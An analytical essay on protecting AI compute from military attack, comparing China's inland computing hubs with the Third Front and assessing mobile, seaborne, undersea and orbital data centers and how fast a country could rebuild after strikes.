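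The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that Chinese industrial output was 10 to 15 percent lower than it would have been without the program. A government review of 1,945 factories and research institutes in the mid-1980s rated 48 percent as successful and 45 percent as basically sound but held back by poor transport, energy supply or management. The other 7 percent could not continue because their sites were so bad. Many plants later moved to cities. The war never came, so nobody knows how much protection the program would have provided.

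The Third Front's railways, power stations and steelworks kept their value best because civilian industry could use them too. If the inland computing hubs disappoint, their substations and fiber lines may similarly remain useful longer than the chips. Four of the eight hubs are in old Third Front territory: Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Chengdu-Chongqing. The computing program also moves facilities inland, but it concentrates them instead of scattering them as the Third Front did.

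### Capacity, idle racks and missing chips

Hanso collected the hubs' reported capacity at the end of 2024 in EFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second). The distances below are rough straight-line distances to the nearest sea.

| Cluster or province | Reported capacity (EFLOPS) | Distance to the sea (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Guizhou (Gui'an) | 55 | 550 |
| Inner Mongolia (Horinger) | 50.6 | 550 |
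| Shaoguan, Greater Bay Area | 50.6 | 250 |
| Gansu (Qingyang) | 50 | 950 |
| Ningxia (Zhongwei) | 31 | 1,100 |
| Zhangjiakou, near Beijing | 22.8 | 250 |
| Sichuan and Chongqing | 18 | 900–1,050 |
| Wuhu, Yangtze River Delta | No total given | 250 |

These numbers add up to 278 EFLOPS, more than the official national total of 268 that September, even though they leave out Shanghai's region and every site outside the hubs. Most likely, some provinces counted 16-bit operations, which AI chips do fastest, while the national total counted 32-bit ones.

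A later figure gives a better sense of scale. A national monitoring system covered 1.37 million PFLOPS of AI computing in June 2026, about 72 percent of China's total, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. If those are 16-bit operations, an Nvidia H100 provides about one PFLOPS, and the whole country had:

$$\frac{1.37}{0.72} \approx 1.9\ \text{million H100-equivalents}$$

That is only about 30 percent more than Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2 alone.

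Much of the inland capacity has gone unused. Officials put rack utilization across the hubs at 63 percent in 2024, according to TechRadar's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs*. But Hanso reports that a Beijing industry association put it at 34 to 41 percent in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. The two figures are compatible if the eastern hubs are much fuller. Rack utilization also overstates how much a data center is used, because it counts a rack as used once it holds a server, even if the server is idle. Irene and Nick cite one western center where less than half the racks were full and the installed servers ran at under 30 percent, so it used less than 15 percent of its computing capacity.

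Distance causes part of the problem, more because of the price of data transmission than because of delay. A private line of one gigabit per second between east and west costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three quarters of the total cost of a computing job. Hanso reports that data leaving Qingyang for the east first travels west to Lanzhou, but this detour adds only a few milliseconds. Servers in Zhongwei even direct driverless security vehicles more than 2,000 kilometers away, according to a 2023 article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

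The shortage of suitable chips is harder to fix. A Chinese trade newspaper reported in March 2026 that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computers, which are poor at AI work, and that American export controls and a lack of skilled staff were holding others back. A data center in Gansu without AI chips would not help China recover from an attack on its AI compute.

Dong, Dong and Ma (2026) compared listed Chinese companies between 2014 and 2023 and found that the program helped them make more use of their data, raised regional growth and lowered carbon intensity. Their data ends less than two years after the program was approved, too early to show whether the later rush of AI construction was worthwhile. The utilization figures are also getting old. Average daily use of AI tokens in China grew more than 1,400-fold in the two years to mid-2026, which may have filled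 some of the empty racks.

### Where Chinese companies train their models

The inland hubs are well suited to training because no user is waiting for a response, but there is little evidence that China's best models are trained in the far west. A Jamestown Foundation article draws on an interview with a data center executive whose company had a subsidiary in Qingyang, probably for training on restricted Nvidia chips. Hanso credits the program with supporting DeepSeek's training, but documents only the deployment of a finished model at Wuhu, in the Yangtze River Delta.

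Irene and Nick cite a government research institute's 2025 ranking of provinces. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, came first, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were fourth and fifth. They conclude that companies mostly build just outside the big eastern cities. That seems right, though Hebei's lead is partly due to the program, because Zhangjiakou is one of its ten clusters and Alibaba has had a large data center there since 2016.

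Chinese companies have moved some frontier training abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training new models in Southeast Asian data centers, where they could use Nvidia chips. An enemy could not bomb those sites without attacking a third country, but the United States might be able to close them to Chinese companies by changing its export rules.

More training could still move inland. In June 2026, Chongqing's government published a plan to serve users in Chongqing from clusters of at least ten thousand AI chips in Xinjiang, in the far northwest.

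### Dispersed between regions, concentrated within them

If the ten clusters held all the computing that the national system monitors, they would average about 137,000 H100-equivalents each, less than a tenth of Colossus 2. An attacker would have to hit several regions, hundreds of kilometers apart, to do as much damage as a single raid on one American campus would. Much of this advantage comes from China's shortage of chips, and the same clusters could become very large targets if supplies improve.

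Within each region, the rules encourage concentration. A 2024 action plan directs new large data centers into the clusters first and encourages local governments to merge small, scattered ones into larger facilities. Qingyang set aside more than 17,000 mu (about 11 square kilometers) for its data center park. One 550-kiloton warhead would flatten ordinary buildings across an area seven times as large. A drone attack would need many more aim points, as at New Carlisle.

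The government also wants to connect public computing facilities nationwide by 2028 under an interconnection plan. A common scheduling system could improve survivability by moving work away from a damaged hub within minutes, but it would also give hackers one system to attack instead of ten.

### What distance from the coast buys

Distance helps most against slow weapons. A long-range drone flying at 185 kilometers per hour needs less than an hour and a half to cross 250 kilometers of land to Zhangjiakou, but about six hours to cover the 1,100 kilometers to Zhongwei. All that time, defenders can track it and shoot at it. Suppose air defenses stop a fifth of incoming drones in every 250 kilometers. The share that reaches a target 250 kilometers inland is 80 percent, and at 1,000 kilometers it is:

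$$0.8^{4} \approx 41\%$$

The attacker then needs about twice as many drones to do the same damage, which helps but does not make the site safe. Ukrainian drones have reached refineries in western Siberia, about 2,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Drones smuggled into the target country would not need to fly that far.

Putting a site inland protects it from cruise missiles mainly by making them more dangerous to launch. Each extra 1,000 kilometers adds only a little over an hour of flight time. But American Tomahawks have a range of about 1,600 kilometers, so a ship could hit Zhangjiakou from up to 1,350 kilometers offshore but would have to come within about 500 kilometers of the coast to reach Zhongwei, well within range of China's aircraft and anti-ship missiles.

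Ballistic missiles remove most of these advantages. An extra thousand kilometers adds only a few minutes to the flight, and intercontinental missiles can reach every hub. Distance still limits where an enemy can launch medium-range missiles from.

Moving inland can also bring data centers closer to other countries. One data center linked to the program is under construction in Xinjiang, about 50 kilometers from Kazakhstan, and Chengdu is closer to India's border than to the sea. Much of the Third Front was far from both the coast and the Soviet border because Mao feared both superpowers. The sites now being built in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia would make much more sense as protection against the American navy than against Russia.

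## Mobile, seaborne and orbital data centers

Putting a data center far inland gives its defenders more time to intercept an attack, but the attacker still knows where to aim. Mobility protects a target only if the attacker loses track of it while it can still do its job. A missile on a truck can sit idle until the order to launch, but a working data center's power supply, heat and data traffic can all reveal its position.

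The area an attacker has to search depends on how fast the target moves and how old his information is when the weapon arrives:

$$\text{search radius} = \text{speed} \times \text{time since last sighting}$$

A truck averaging 50 kilometers per hour could be 100 kilometers away after two hours, while a barge towed at 9 kilometers per hour could be only 18 kilometers away. Speed doesn't help if the attacker can watch the target continuously or calculate its path in advance.

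### Containers on trucks

For almost two decades, companies have sold data centers built into shipping containers. Microsoft introduced one in 2020 for field headquarters and disaster relief, and Amazon began offering one to the Pentagon in 2023. In 2025 the startup Armada announced a larger unit, Leviathan, with about a megawatt of power.

With chips like those at Colossus 2, one megawatt powers about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Five one-megawatt units would cover even the generous estimate of what the American armed forces used for inference during the Iran campaign. Replacing a 1-gigawatt campus would take about 1,000 units, each with its own power supply, cooling and data link.

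Away from the grid, a unit would probably run on diesel. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40 percent of that into electricity. If cooling and other equipment add 20 percent to the chips' demand, one unit burns:

$$\frac{1{,}200\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h}}{4\ \text{kWh per liter}} = 7{,}200\ \text{liters a day}$$

A large road tanker carries about 30,000 liters, enough to supply one unit for four days. A thousand units would need 240 tanker loads every day, and an enemy could follow the tankers to find the containers.

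Heat is just as hard to conceal. The unit burns fuel at a rate of 3 megawatts, and almost all of that energy leaves as warm air and exhaust. Its generator would run day and night, producing about as much power as a main battle tank's engine at full throttle. Drones with thermal cameras regularly find vehicles that give off much less heat.

Plugging a container into the grid solves the fuel problem and removes 60 percent of the heat. The remaining 1.2 megawatts of heat would not look unusual in an industrial district. A government could wire several hundred warehouses and move a few dozen containers among them, much as the Air Force planned to move MX missiles among shelters. A simple decoy made of an electric heater and some fans can imitate a data center's power use and warm air. But the utility's records would list every connection, so an enemy who hacked the utility would learn which warehouses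 to watch.

Moving also takes time away from computing, because a container can't work on the road. Suppose a crew needs two hours to connect a unit, two to pack it up and one to drive to the next site. If the attacker needs $T$ hours to find and hit a newly arrived unit, the crew has to leave within that time, and the share of time spent working is at most:

$$\frac{T-4}{T+1}$$

The unit can work 80 percent of the time against an attacker who needs 24 hours, but only 29 percent of the time against one who needs six. In the second case, most of the fleet is packing, driving or unpacking at any moment.

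Data links limit the containers to inference. By the operation counts used earlier for military inference, a 1-megawatt unit might produce 600,000 tokens a second. At four bytes each, that is only about 19 megabits per second. One or two satellite terminals could send that much, although an enemy might detect their radio signals. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, gives a median download speed of 225 megabits per second for home users of its Starlink network. At that speed, a container would need about 20 hours to receive one 2-terabyte update to a model's weights, so even low-communication training would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

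### Barges that stay in port

Developers mostly want floating data centers for quick construction and cooling water rather than protection. A data center in Stockton, California, has operated for several years on a barge with a 1970s hull. In MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers*, Elliott Bay Design Group, which helped design the Stockton facility, says such barges take two to three years to design and deploy, compared with five to eight for large sites on land. That comparison is too favorable to barges, given Carnegie's estimate that a typical American project on land takes 24 months.

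The firm also considers power the biggest obstacle at sea, as the newer projects illustrate. Seatrium, a Singapore shipbuilder, has preliminary approval from a ship-classification company for a 30-megawatt barge that generates its own power. But the barge has no engine to move it and stays moored to a jetty, according to the trade magazine Offshore. The Japanese companies Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Hitachi plan to convert old ships, with the first ready in 2027 at the earliest. These ships would also stay in port and depend on data links to land, according to Maruccia's *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*.

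Another Japanese group, led by the shipping company NYK, chose a port design for the same practical reasons. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) reports that the group sees the port version as a step toward sites farther offshore, where access, communications and independent power are still significant problems.

Larger designs exist only as proposals. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes concepts of up to 200 megawatts. The startup Atomarine proposes barges of 75 to 100 megawatts, with a gas-burning power ship moored beside them. The company says on its website, *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, that it will switch to nuclear reactors later.

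A moored barge fails the tracking test as clearly as a building does, but its owner can tow it away when a war seems likely. At 9 kilometers per hour, a tug would take it about 216 kilometers in a day, far enough to escape short-range rockets but not long-range drones. The barge would be out of service during the trip and would need another port with enough power and a suitable data connection. A government could prepare those connections in advance for much less than the cost of a second data center.

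### Ships at sea

A ship that leaves port has to make all its own electricity. Suppose it carries 100 megawatts of computing equipment and needs another 10 megawatts for cooling and other systems. Efficient marine engines burn about 0.18 kilograms of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so the daily demand is:

$$110{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h} \times 0.18\ \text{kg/kWh} \approx 475\ \text{tonnes}$$

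The largest container ships can hold roughly 10,000 tonnes of fuel, which would power a data center on board for three weeks, not counting propulsion. A tanker would then have to refuel the ship at sea. A reactor would remove the need for tankers. Russia has run a 70-megawatt floating nuclear power station at the Arctic port of Pevek since 2019, but it can't move under its own power.

Ships are easier to find than they used to be. International rules require merchant ships over 300 tons on international voyages to broadcast their identity and position. A captain can switch the transmitter off, but radar satellites can detect a large steel ship at night and through cloud, and private companies sell the images. If a satellite passes every two hours and the ship travels at 30 kilometers per hour, the attacker has to search a circle with a radius of 60 kilometers, which an aircraft could do fairly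 quickly.

The ship's heat would matter less than its size. At that speed, mixing the 110 megawatts of waste heat from its computing equipment through a channel of water 50 meters wide and 10 meters deep would warm the water by only about 0.01°C.

The ship's safety therefore depends on who is looking for it. Iran would have great difficulty tracking and reaching a ship in the South Atlantic, but China or the United States could probably do both. By Epoch AI's rule, the ship would carry about $2.6 billion of servers and networking equipment, and one torpedo could sink all of it. An owner would want an escort, but that would make the ship more conspicuous.

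A data center's legal position also changes as it moves. In port, the host country's laws apply, so its government can close the site. Within 200 nautical miles of the shore, a coastal state controls the building of fixed installations, so a permanently moored platform would need its permission. On the high seas, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and in peacetime foreign navies generally may not board it without that country's consent. In wartime, a navy may capture enemy merchant ships and attack any that make an effective contribution to military action, which would probably include a ship running targeting software for an army.

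Wave-powered platforms could stay at sea without fuel deliveries. The Scottish company Mocean Energy has designed one, Blue Core, that would combine wave power, solar panels and batteries to supply 500 kilowatts to 1 megawatt. It would connect by satellite and mostly do inference. Offshore reports that Mocean has tested the underlying power system at sea for 18 months, but the data center is still a concept. A scattered group of these platforms would work much like dispersed small sites, except that any passing boat could reach them.

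### On the seabed and inside a submarine

Microsoft's Project Natick tested whether a sealed data center could run underwater without repairs. In 2018 the company lowered a steel cylinder with 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, about 35 meters down, and connected it to shore by cable. When engineers raised it two years later, its servers had failed at one eighth the rate of a similar group on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping into equipment. It later ended the project without building a commercial version.

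Natick drew 240 kilowatts at most, so it would take more than 4,000 such cylinders to match a gigawatt campus. China has gone further commercially, with underwater data centers off Hainan and Shanghai. The Shanghai project, finished in 2025, has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts and gets power from an offshore wind farm.

Water hides underwater data centers from satellites and protects them from most drones, but they don't move. Each depends on a cable that runs to a known place on shore. A ship dragging its anchor could cut the cable, and the owner might never find out whether the captain did it deliberately.

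A nuclear submarine is the one platform that can hide from a capable enemy for weeks. It probably has enough power, since a submarine cruising slowly uses only part of what its reactor can supply, and a megawatt for chips seems plausible. Its main weakness is communication, as Wohlstetter found with missile submarines. A deeply submerged submarine can receive very-low-frequency radio at a few hundred bits per second, but to reply it has to raise or float an antenna, which makes it easier to find. It could preserve a copy of a model or run one for its own crew, but it couldn't serve an army ashore without giving up much of its concealment.

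### What companies have put in orbit

Several companies want to move AI compute into space, where solar panels can get nearly continuous sunlight and construction wouldn't face local opposition, but they have launched very little of it so far.

In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 on a satellite weighing 60 kilograms, according to IEEE Spectrum. According to The Next Web, the chip ran Google's Gemma language model and was the first to train a language model in orbit. The company then planned a 200-kilowatt satellite for October 2026.

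Google launched the first test satellite for its Project Suncatcher on October 1, 2026. The refrigerator-sized satellite carries four TPUs, which can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool, as Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports. Google eventually wants clusters of 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of one another and exchanging data by laser. It plans to test the lasers on two satellites in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*.

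SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved its application for Starmind, a system of up to one million data center satellites. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the plan. The license requires one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040.

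Each Starmind satellite would be 70 to 75 meters across and generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. An average of 175 kilowatts would go to computing, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, so a gigawatt of computing power would take about 5,700 satellites. On December 1, NVIDIA announced a computer for the satellites with 72 GPUs, as many as one of its standard racks on the ground. SpaceX's president has said launches will begin in 2027, but the prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest date.

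### Heat and launch costs

In space, a satellite can get rid of heat only by radiating it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off:

$$P = 2A\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

Here $A$ is the panel's area, $\varepsilon$ is how well its surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good one), $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. Starmind's 110-square-meter radiator would have to run at about 80°C to shed 175 kilowatts and about 113°C to shed 250 kilowatts, even ignoring heat it absorbs from the Earth. The chips would be hotter than the radiator. By comparison, Nvidia's newest racks on the ground take in cooling water at around 45°C. SpaceX may intend to run the chips hot, or to use peak power only briefly.

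Another published estimate of radiator area is almost twice as high. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) gives about 13,000 square feet per megawatt, or 1.2 square kilometers for a gigawatt.

The other large obstacle is weight. SpaceX's plans assume more than 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt of computing would weigh 10,000 tonnes, more than the roughly 7,400 tonnes that SpaceX had put into orbit by March 2026. Launching that much would take about 100 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, each carrying a full 100 tonnes. Starship's current version first reached orbit in September 2026, but it has not yet carried a full load or shown that it can fly again quickly.

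At $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of data center capacity into orbit would cost $15 billion to $29 billion. Land, buildings and utility works for a gigawatt on Earth cost about $12 billion. At Google's target of $200 per kilogram, launch would cost only $2 billion, and orbit could become competitive if the satellites were also cheap. Google doesn't expect that price before about 2035. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability," as The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports. Companies have to list such risks for investors, so the warning is weaker evidence than the launch figures.

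### Satellites move without hiding

A satellite 500 kilometers up is among the easiest targets to follow, even though it travels at 7.6 kilometers per second, far faster than any truck or ship. Gravity determines its path, so anyone who has measured its orbit can predict where it will be hours later. Amateurs with small telescopes track even secret military satellites.

A burn that changes a satellite's speed by one meter per second puts it about 260 kilometers from its predicted position a day later. That could spoil an attack based on old position data, but radar would soon find a 70-meter object again, and every burn uses propellant. Starmind's heat would also be easy to detect. Astronomers told the FCC that the heat could interfere with infrared observations, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026).

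Safety rules make concealment even harder. Breaking Defense reports that a July 2026 licensing reform requires American operators to share tracking data to prevent collisions. A company flying a million satellites could not plausibly ask for an exemption.

Any protection in orbit would therefore come from dispersal. Under Epoch AI's rule, each satellite would carry about $4.6 million of servers and networking equipment, and launching the 1.75-tonne satellite at current prices would add $2.6 million to $5.1 million. An American SM-3 interceptor, the type of missile the US Navy used to destroy a satellite in 2008, costs more than $10 million. The cost-exchange ratio would be around 1 or higher, which is far better for the defender than when a cheap drone hits a $2 billion building. No country has anywhere near 5,700 such interceptors.

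An attacker would want to affect many satellites at once, and might use debris to do it. When Russia destroyed an old satellite at about 480 kilometers in 2021, it created some 1,500 trackable fragments, most of which fell back within a few years. A Chinese test at about 860 kilometers in 2007 created more than 3,000, many of which are still in orbit. Starmind's license covers 500 to 1,002 kilometers, so the fleet could face both short-lived and long-lasting debris. SpaceX still has to give the FCC a final debris plan for satellites above 600 kilometers, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

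Debris would also threaten the attacker's own satellites. That should discourage China, which depends heavily on space, much more than North Korea. Google's proposed 81-satellite clusters would be especially exposed, since fragments from one satellite could hit others less than a kilometer away. An attacker might need to shatter only one satellite to disable the whole cluster.

A nuclear explosion in orbit would be worse. An American test 400 kilometers above the Pacific in 1962 filled nearby space with radiation that disabled several of the two dozen or so satellites then in orbit. A similar explosion today could ruin thousands over the following weeks, whichever country owned them. An attacker might also try to hack the software that controls the fleet, or the Starlink network that Starmind would use to reach the ground.

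### Matching tasks to platforms

The first computing jobs in orbit will probably be small. Satellites collect more pictures than their radio links can send down, so it makes sense to analyze the pictures on board and transmit only the result, such as a missile warning. Saxena quotes a startup founder who expects defense agencies to be early customers for this. NVIDIA also presents its space computer as suited to inference.

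Frontier training in orbit is much further off. A Starlink laser carries roughly 100 gigabits per second, so two satellites could exchange a 2-terabyte list of weight changes in less than three minutes, which is fast enough for low-communication training. But a gigawatt-scale run would have to coordinate thousands of satellites, whereas training Covenant-72B involved about 20 participants. Technicians also could not reach the satellites to replace failed chips.

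| Platform | Can the attacker lose track of it? | Power | Good use | Poor use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Yes, if it moves often or sits among similar buildings | About 1 MW each | Inference in the field; a reserve copy of a model | Frontier training |
| Moored barge | No | 30–100 MW | Extra inference capacity; leaving before a war | Staying in service under attack |
| Ship at sea | For hours, from an enemy with few satellites | Perhaps 100 MW, with fuel for three weeks | Reserve inference far from a regional war | Long training runs |
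| Seabed cylinder | No, because the cable leads to it | 0.24 MW for Natick | Protected storage and local inference | Anything that needs frequent upgrades |
| Submarine | Yes, while it stays silent | Perhaps a few MW | Keeping weights safe; serving its own crew | Serving users ashore |
| Satellite | No | 175 kW each | Analyzing images in orbit; later, general inference | Frontier training |

For most governments, containers are the only one of these options worth buying soon as protection. OODA Loop's *Subsea, Space, and AI Sovereign Power* (2025) recommends "hidden fallback nodes," and a container is easiest to hide when it is switched off. Ten 1-megawatt units would cost roughly $380 million at Epoch AI's rate for large campuses, and probably more at this small scale. Five could run at military bases, where the owner accepts that an enemy may find them, while the other five wait in ordinary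 warehouses that already have power and fiber. The idle units would give off no heat and burn no fuel until the first five failed, then could take over within hours. Storing an older AI model on them would limit the loss if a thief found an unguarded warehouse.

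## Rebuilding after a strike

Idle containers could keep the most urgent services going, but a country that had lost most of its strategic compute would still need to replace it. How long that takes depends largely on how fast the country was building before the attack.

### Why growth shortens a setback

Suppose a country's compute triples every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, and a strike destroys 90 percent of it. If the compute before the strike counts as 1, the strike leaves 0.1. New chips and buildings that arrive on the original schedule add $3^t - 1$ over the next $t$ years, so the old level returns when:

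$$0.1 + (3^t - 1) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 1.9}{\ln 3} \approx 0.58\ \text{years, or 7 months}$$

Recovery is this quick because the country was due to add twice as much compute in the next year as it had before the strike. Even if the strike destroyed all of that existing compute, the country would be back to its old level in under eight months.

Recovery takes much longer if the planned additions stop and growth has to restart from whatever survives:

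$$0.1 \times 3^t = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}$$

If additions continue, the country is four months behind its original schedule a year after the strike and about one month behind after two years. If growth instead restarts from the surviving compute at the same rate, the country stays 2.1 years behind.

Current growth estimates fall on either side of the illustrative rate. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that quarterly additions have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the faster rate, the two recovery times are 6 months and 1.9 years. At the slower rate, which is probably the better guide to the next few years, they are 8 months and 2.5 years. Both growth rates are worldwide, and a single country's capacity could grow faster or slower.

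The first case is plausible. A typical American data center takes two years to build, so much of the capacity due next year would already be under construction on the day of the strike. To cause the longer delay, an attacker would also have to hit the unfinished sites.

### A simulation of strikes on the United States and China

A published simulation uses similar reasoning to estimate how long strikes would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It begins with the amount of effective compute needed to train a model of a given ability:

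$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

If a better algorithm reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles without new chips. The simulation takes worldwide compute growth from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and each country's share and the sizes of its sites from Epoch AI's data. It puts China's share of the world's compute at about 14 percent now and 9 percent by the time of the strike, assuming the United States will partly close off smuggling and remote access. It uses the AI Futures Project's model of algorithmic progress, in which more research compute speeds up progress. It then removes some compute on a chosen date and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

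| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | The leading chip and packaging plants | Longest delay nearly ten times as long, but only for an early attack |
| Medium | Existing compute and chip supply together | A similar longest delay, and later attacks still work |
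| Maximal | Both, then 90 percent of new compute every month | The most effective |

The author estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was three years or less in every scenario. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, and each might need separate strikes on its halls or grid connection.

Destroying several dozen sites may not be enough. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold 45 percent of the world's compute, and the United States has 72 percent. Even if all 99 were American, destroying them would remove only about 63 percent of the country's compute. The simulation assumes that future compute will be more concentrated, which is plausible if companies keep building larger campuses.

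The defender can recover much of the loss by reassigning the compute that survives. In the simulation, the leading company gets 90% of the country's remaining compute and of everything built later, and uses all of it for research and training. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. After an attack on chip supply alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

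That result is less strange than it looks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so the American share at the end of 2025 was about 11 million. OpenAI used about 0.85 million for research and training. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of American compute would leave 1.1 million. Nine tenths of the remainder is:

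$$0.9 \times 1.1 \approx 1.0\ \text{million}$$

OpenAI would have slightly more compute for research than before the attack, while nearly everyone else in the country would have almost none.

The surviving chips would be less useful than their number suggests, because an attacker would hit the largest campuses first, leaving older chips at scattered sites that suit experiments better than a frontier training run. The pool of chips that a government could take from other owners and reassign may also shrink. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects that the top developers could hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

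### Would research and investment continue?

The simulation depends heavily on continued progress in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving about every eight months, a country that lost 90 percent of its compute and never bought another chip could match its old results after:

$$8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27\ \text{months}$$

If its compute also tripled every year from the surviving 10 percent, the wait would fall to 13 months.

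*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against MAIM on the grounds that attacks on big clusters can't stop algorithmic advances that don't depend on them. It adds that better algorithms and distributed training may eventually make big data centers unnecessary for pushing past the current frontier.

But algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. If the loss of compute halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the 13 months would become 17. Some improvements may work only on very large models, and researchers with small clusters might never discover them. As AI agents take over more of the research, destroying chips will increasingly have the same effect as removing researchers. The simulation's link between algorithmic progress and compute is therefore justified, although nobody has measured how suddenly losing 90 percent of compute would affect that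 progress.

The assumption about money is weaker. The simulation has the defender keep to its original construction schedule, although the author acknowledges that a strike would frighten private investors. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of the country's GDP, mostly on data centers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position need outside investors, who could leave quickly after an attack.

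Recovery would still be fairly quick if investment fell sharply. If only half of the planned additions arrived, a country growing at the illustrative rate would return to its old level in 11 months instead of 7. Replacing the missing half would cost the government about 1 percent of GDP a year, which is expensive, but a country at war over AI could afford it.

A lack of insurance could stop private construction sooner than a lack of cash, because ordinary property policies exclude war and lenders usually want insurance on what they finance. The United States dealt with this in 1942 by creating the War Damage Corporation, which insured private property against enemy attack. A similar agency for data centers would need legislation, which would be better drafted before a war.

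### What sets the pace in practice

These calculations treat compute as a single quantity, but a data center cannot run without chips, a building and electricity, so whichever takes longest to replace determines how long rebuilding takes.

If the chip plants are intact, replacing the chips is probably not the slowest part of rebuilding. An advanced chip takes about four months to make, but the number the plants can supply matters more. If world capacity grew 3.3-fold in 2025, about 10 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents were added that year. If additions then grew 2.5-fold, the world would make about 26 million in 2026, and the United States would get about 19 million at its usual share. Replacing 90 percent of the 11 million it had before would take about six months of that supply.

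Electrical equipment looks much harder to replace. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports average waits in mid-2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear. pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. The Korean manufacturer HD Hyundai Electric has more than three years of orders to fill, according to Cyprus Mail's *Not just Nvidia* (2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits, of over a year for most power transformers and over two years for the largest. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect shortages to get worse, with supply well behind demand as early as 2027, according to Trapnell's *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (2026).

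Most of these waits are probably time in a queue. Some equipment that now takes three or four years to arrive used to take less than one, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. A government can put an urgent order at the front of the queue, and the factories could fill it. If the United States lost 90 percent of its roughly 25 gigawatts of AI capacity, it would have to replace equipment for about 29 gigawatts, including cooling and other loads. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026 alone (a gigavolt-ampere is roughly a gigawatt here). Power passes through several transformers on its way to a chip, so the transformer capacity needed would be two or three times as high, still well within that new manufacturing capacity.

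Giving data centers priority for new transformers delays deliveries to other buyers, including power stations and hospitals. Priority also doesn't help if the materials for making transformers run out. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer of the special steel in transformer cores, so an attacker could slow repairs across the country by hitting that one company. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that small shortages of this steel or of copper can delay data centers by years.

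Waits for gas turbines are longer still, and estimates differ even within one manufacturer, Siemens Energy. In April a sales executive there said the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). Another executive told S&P Global that slots for 2029 and 2030 were still filling up, and the chief executive put the wait at about three years, according to EUCI. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) gives delivery times of up to five years. By late 2025 customers were ordering turbines faster than factories could make them, with orders of 110 gigawatts against a capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*.

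Building off the grid does not avoid these shortages. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that on-site power systems use many of the same parts. It estimates that disruptions to the supply of grid equipment could reduce the power capacity available in 2030 by 7 to 31 percent. In August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over the risks of foreign-made grid equipment.

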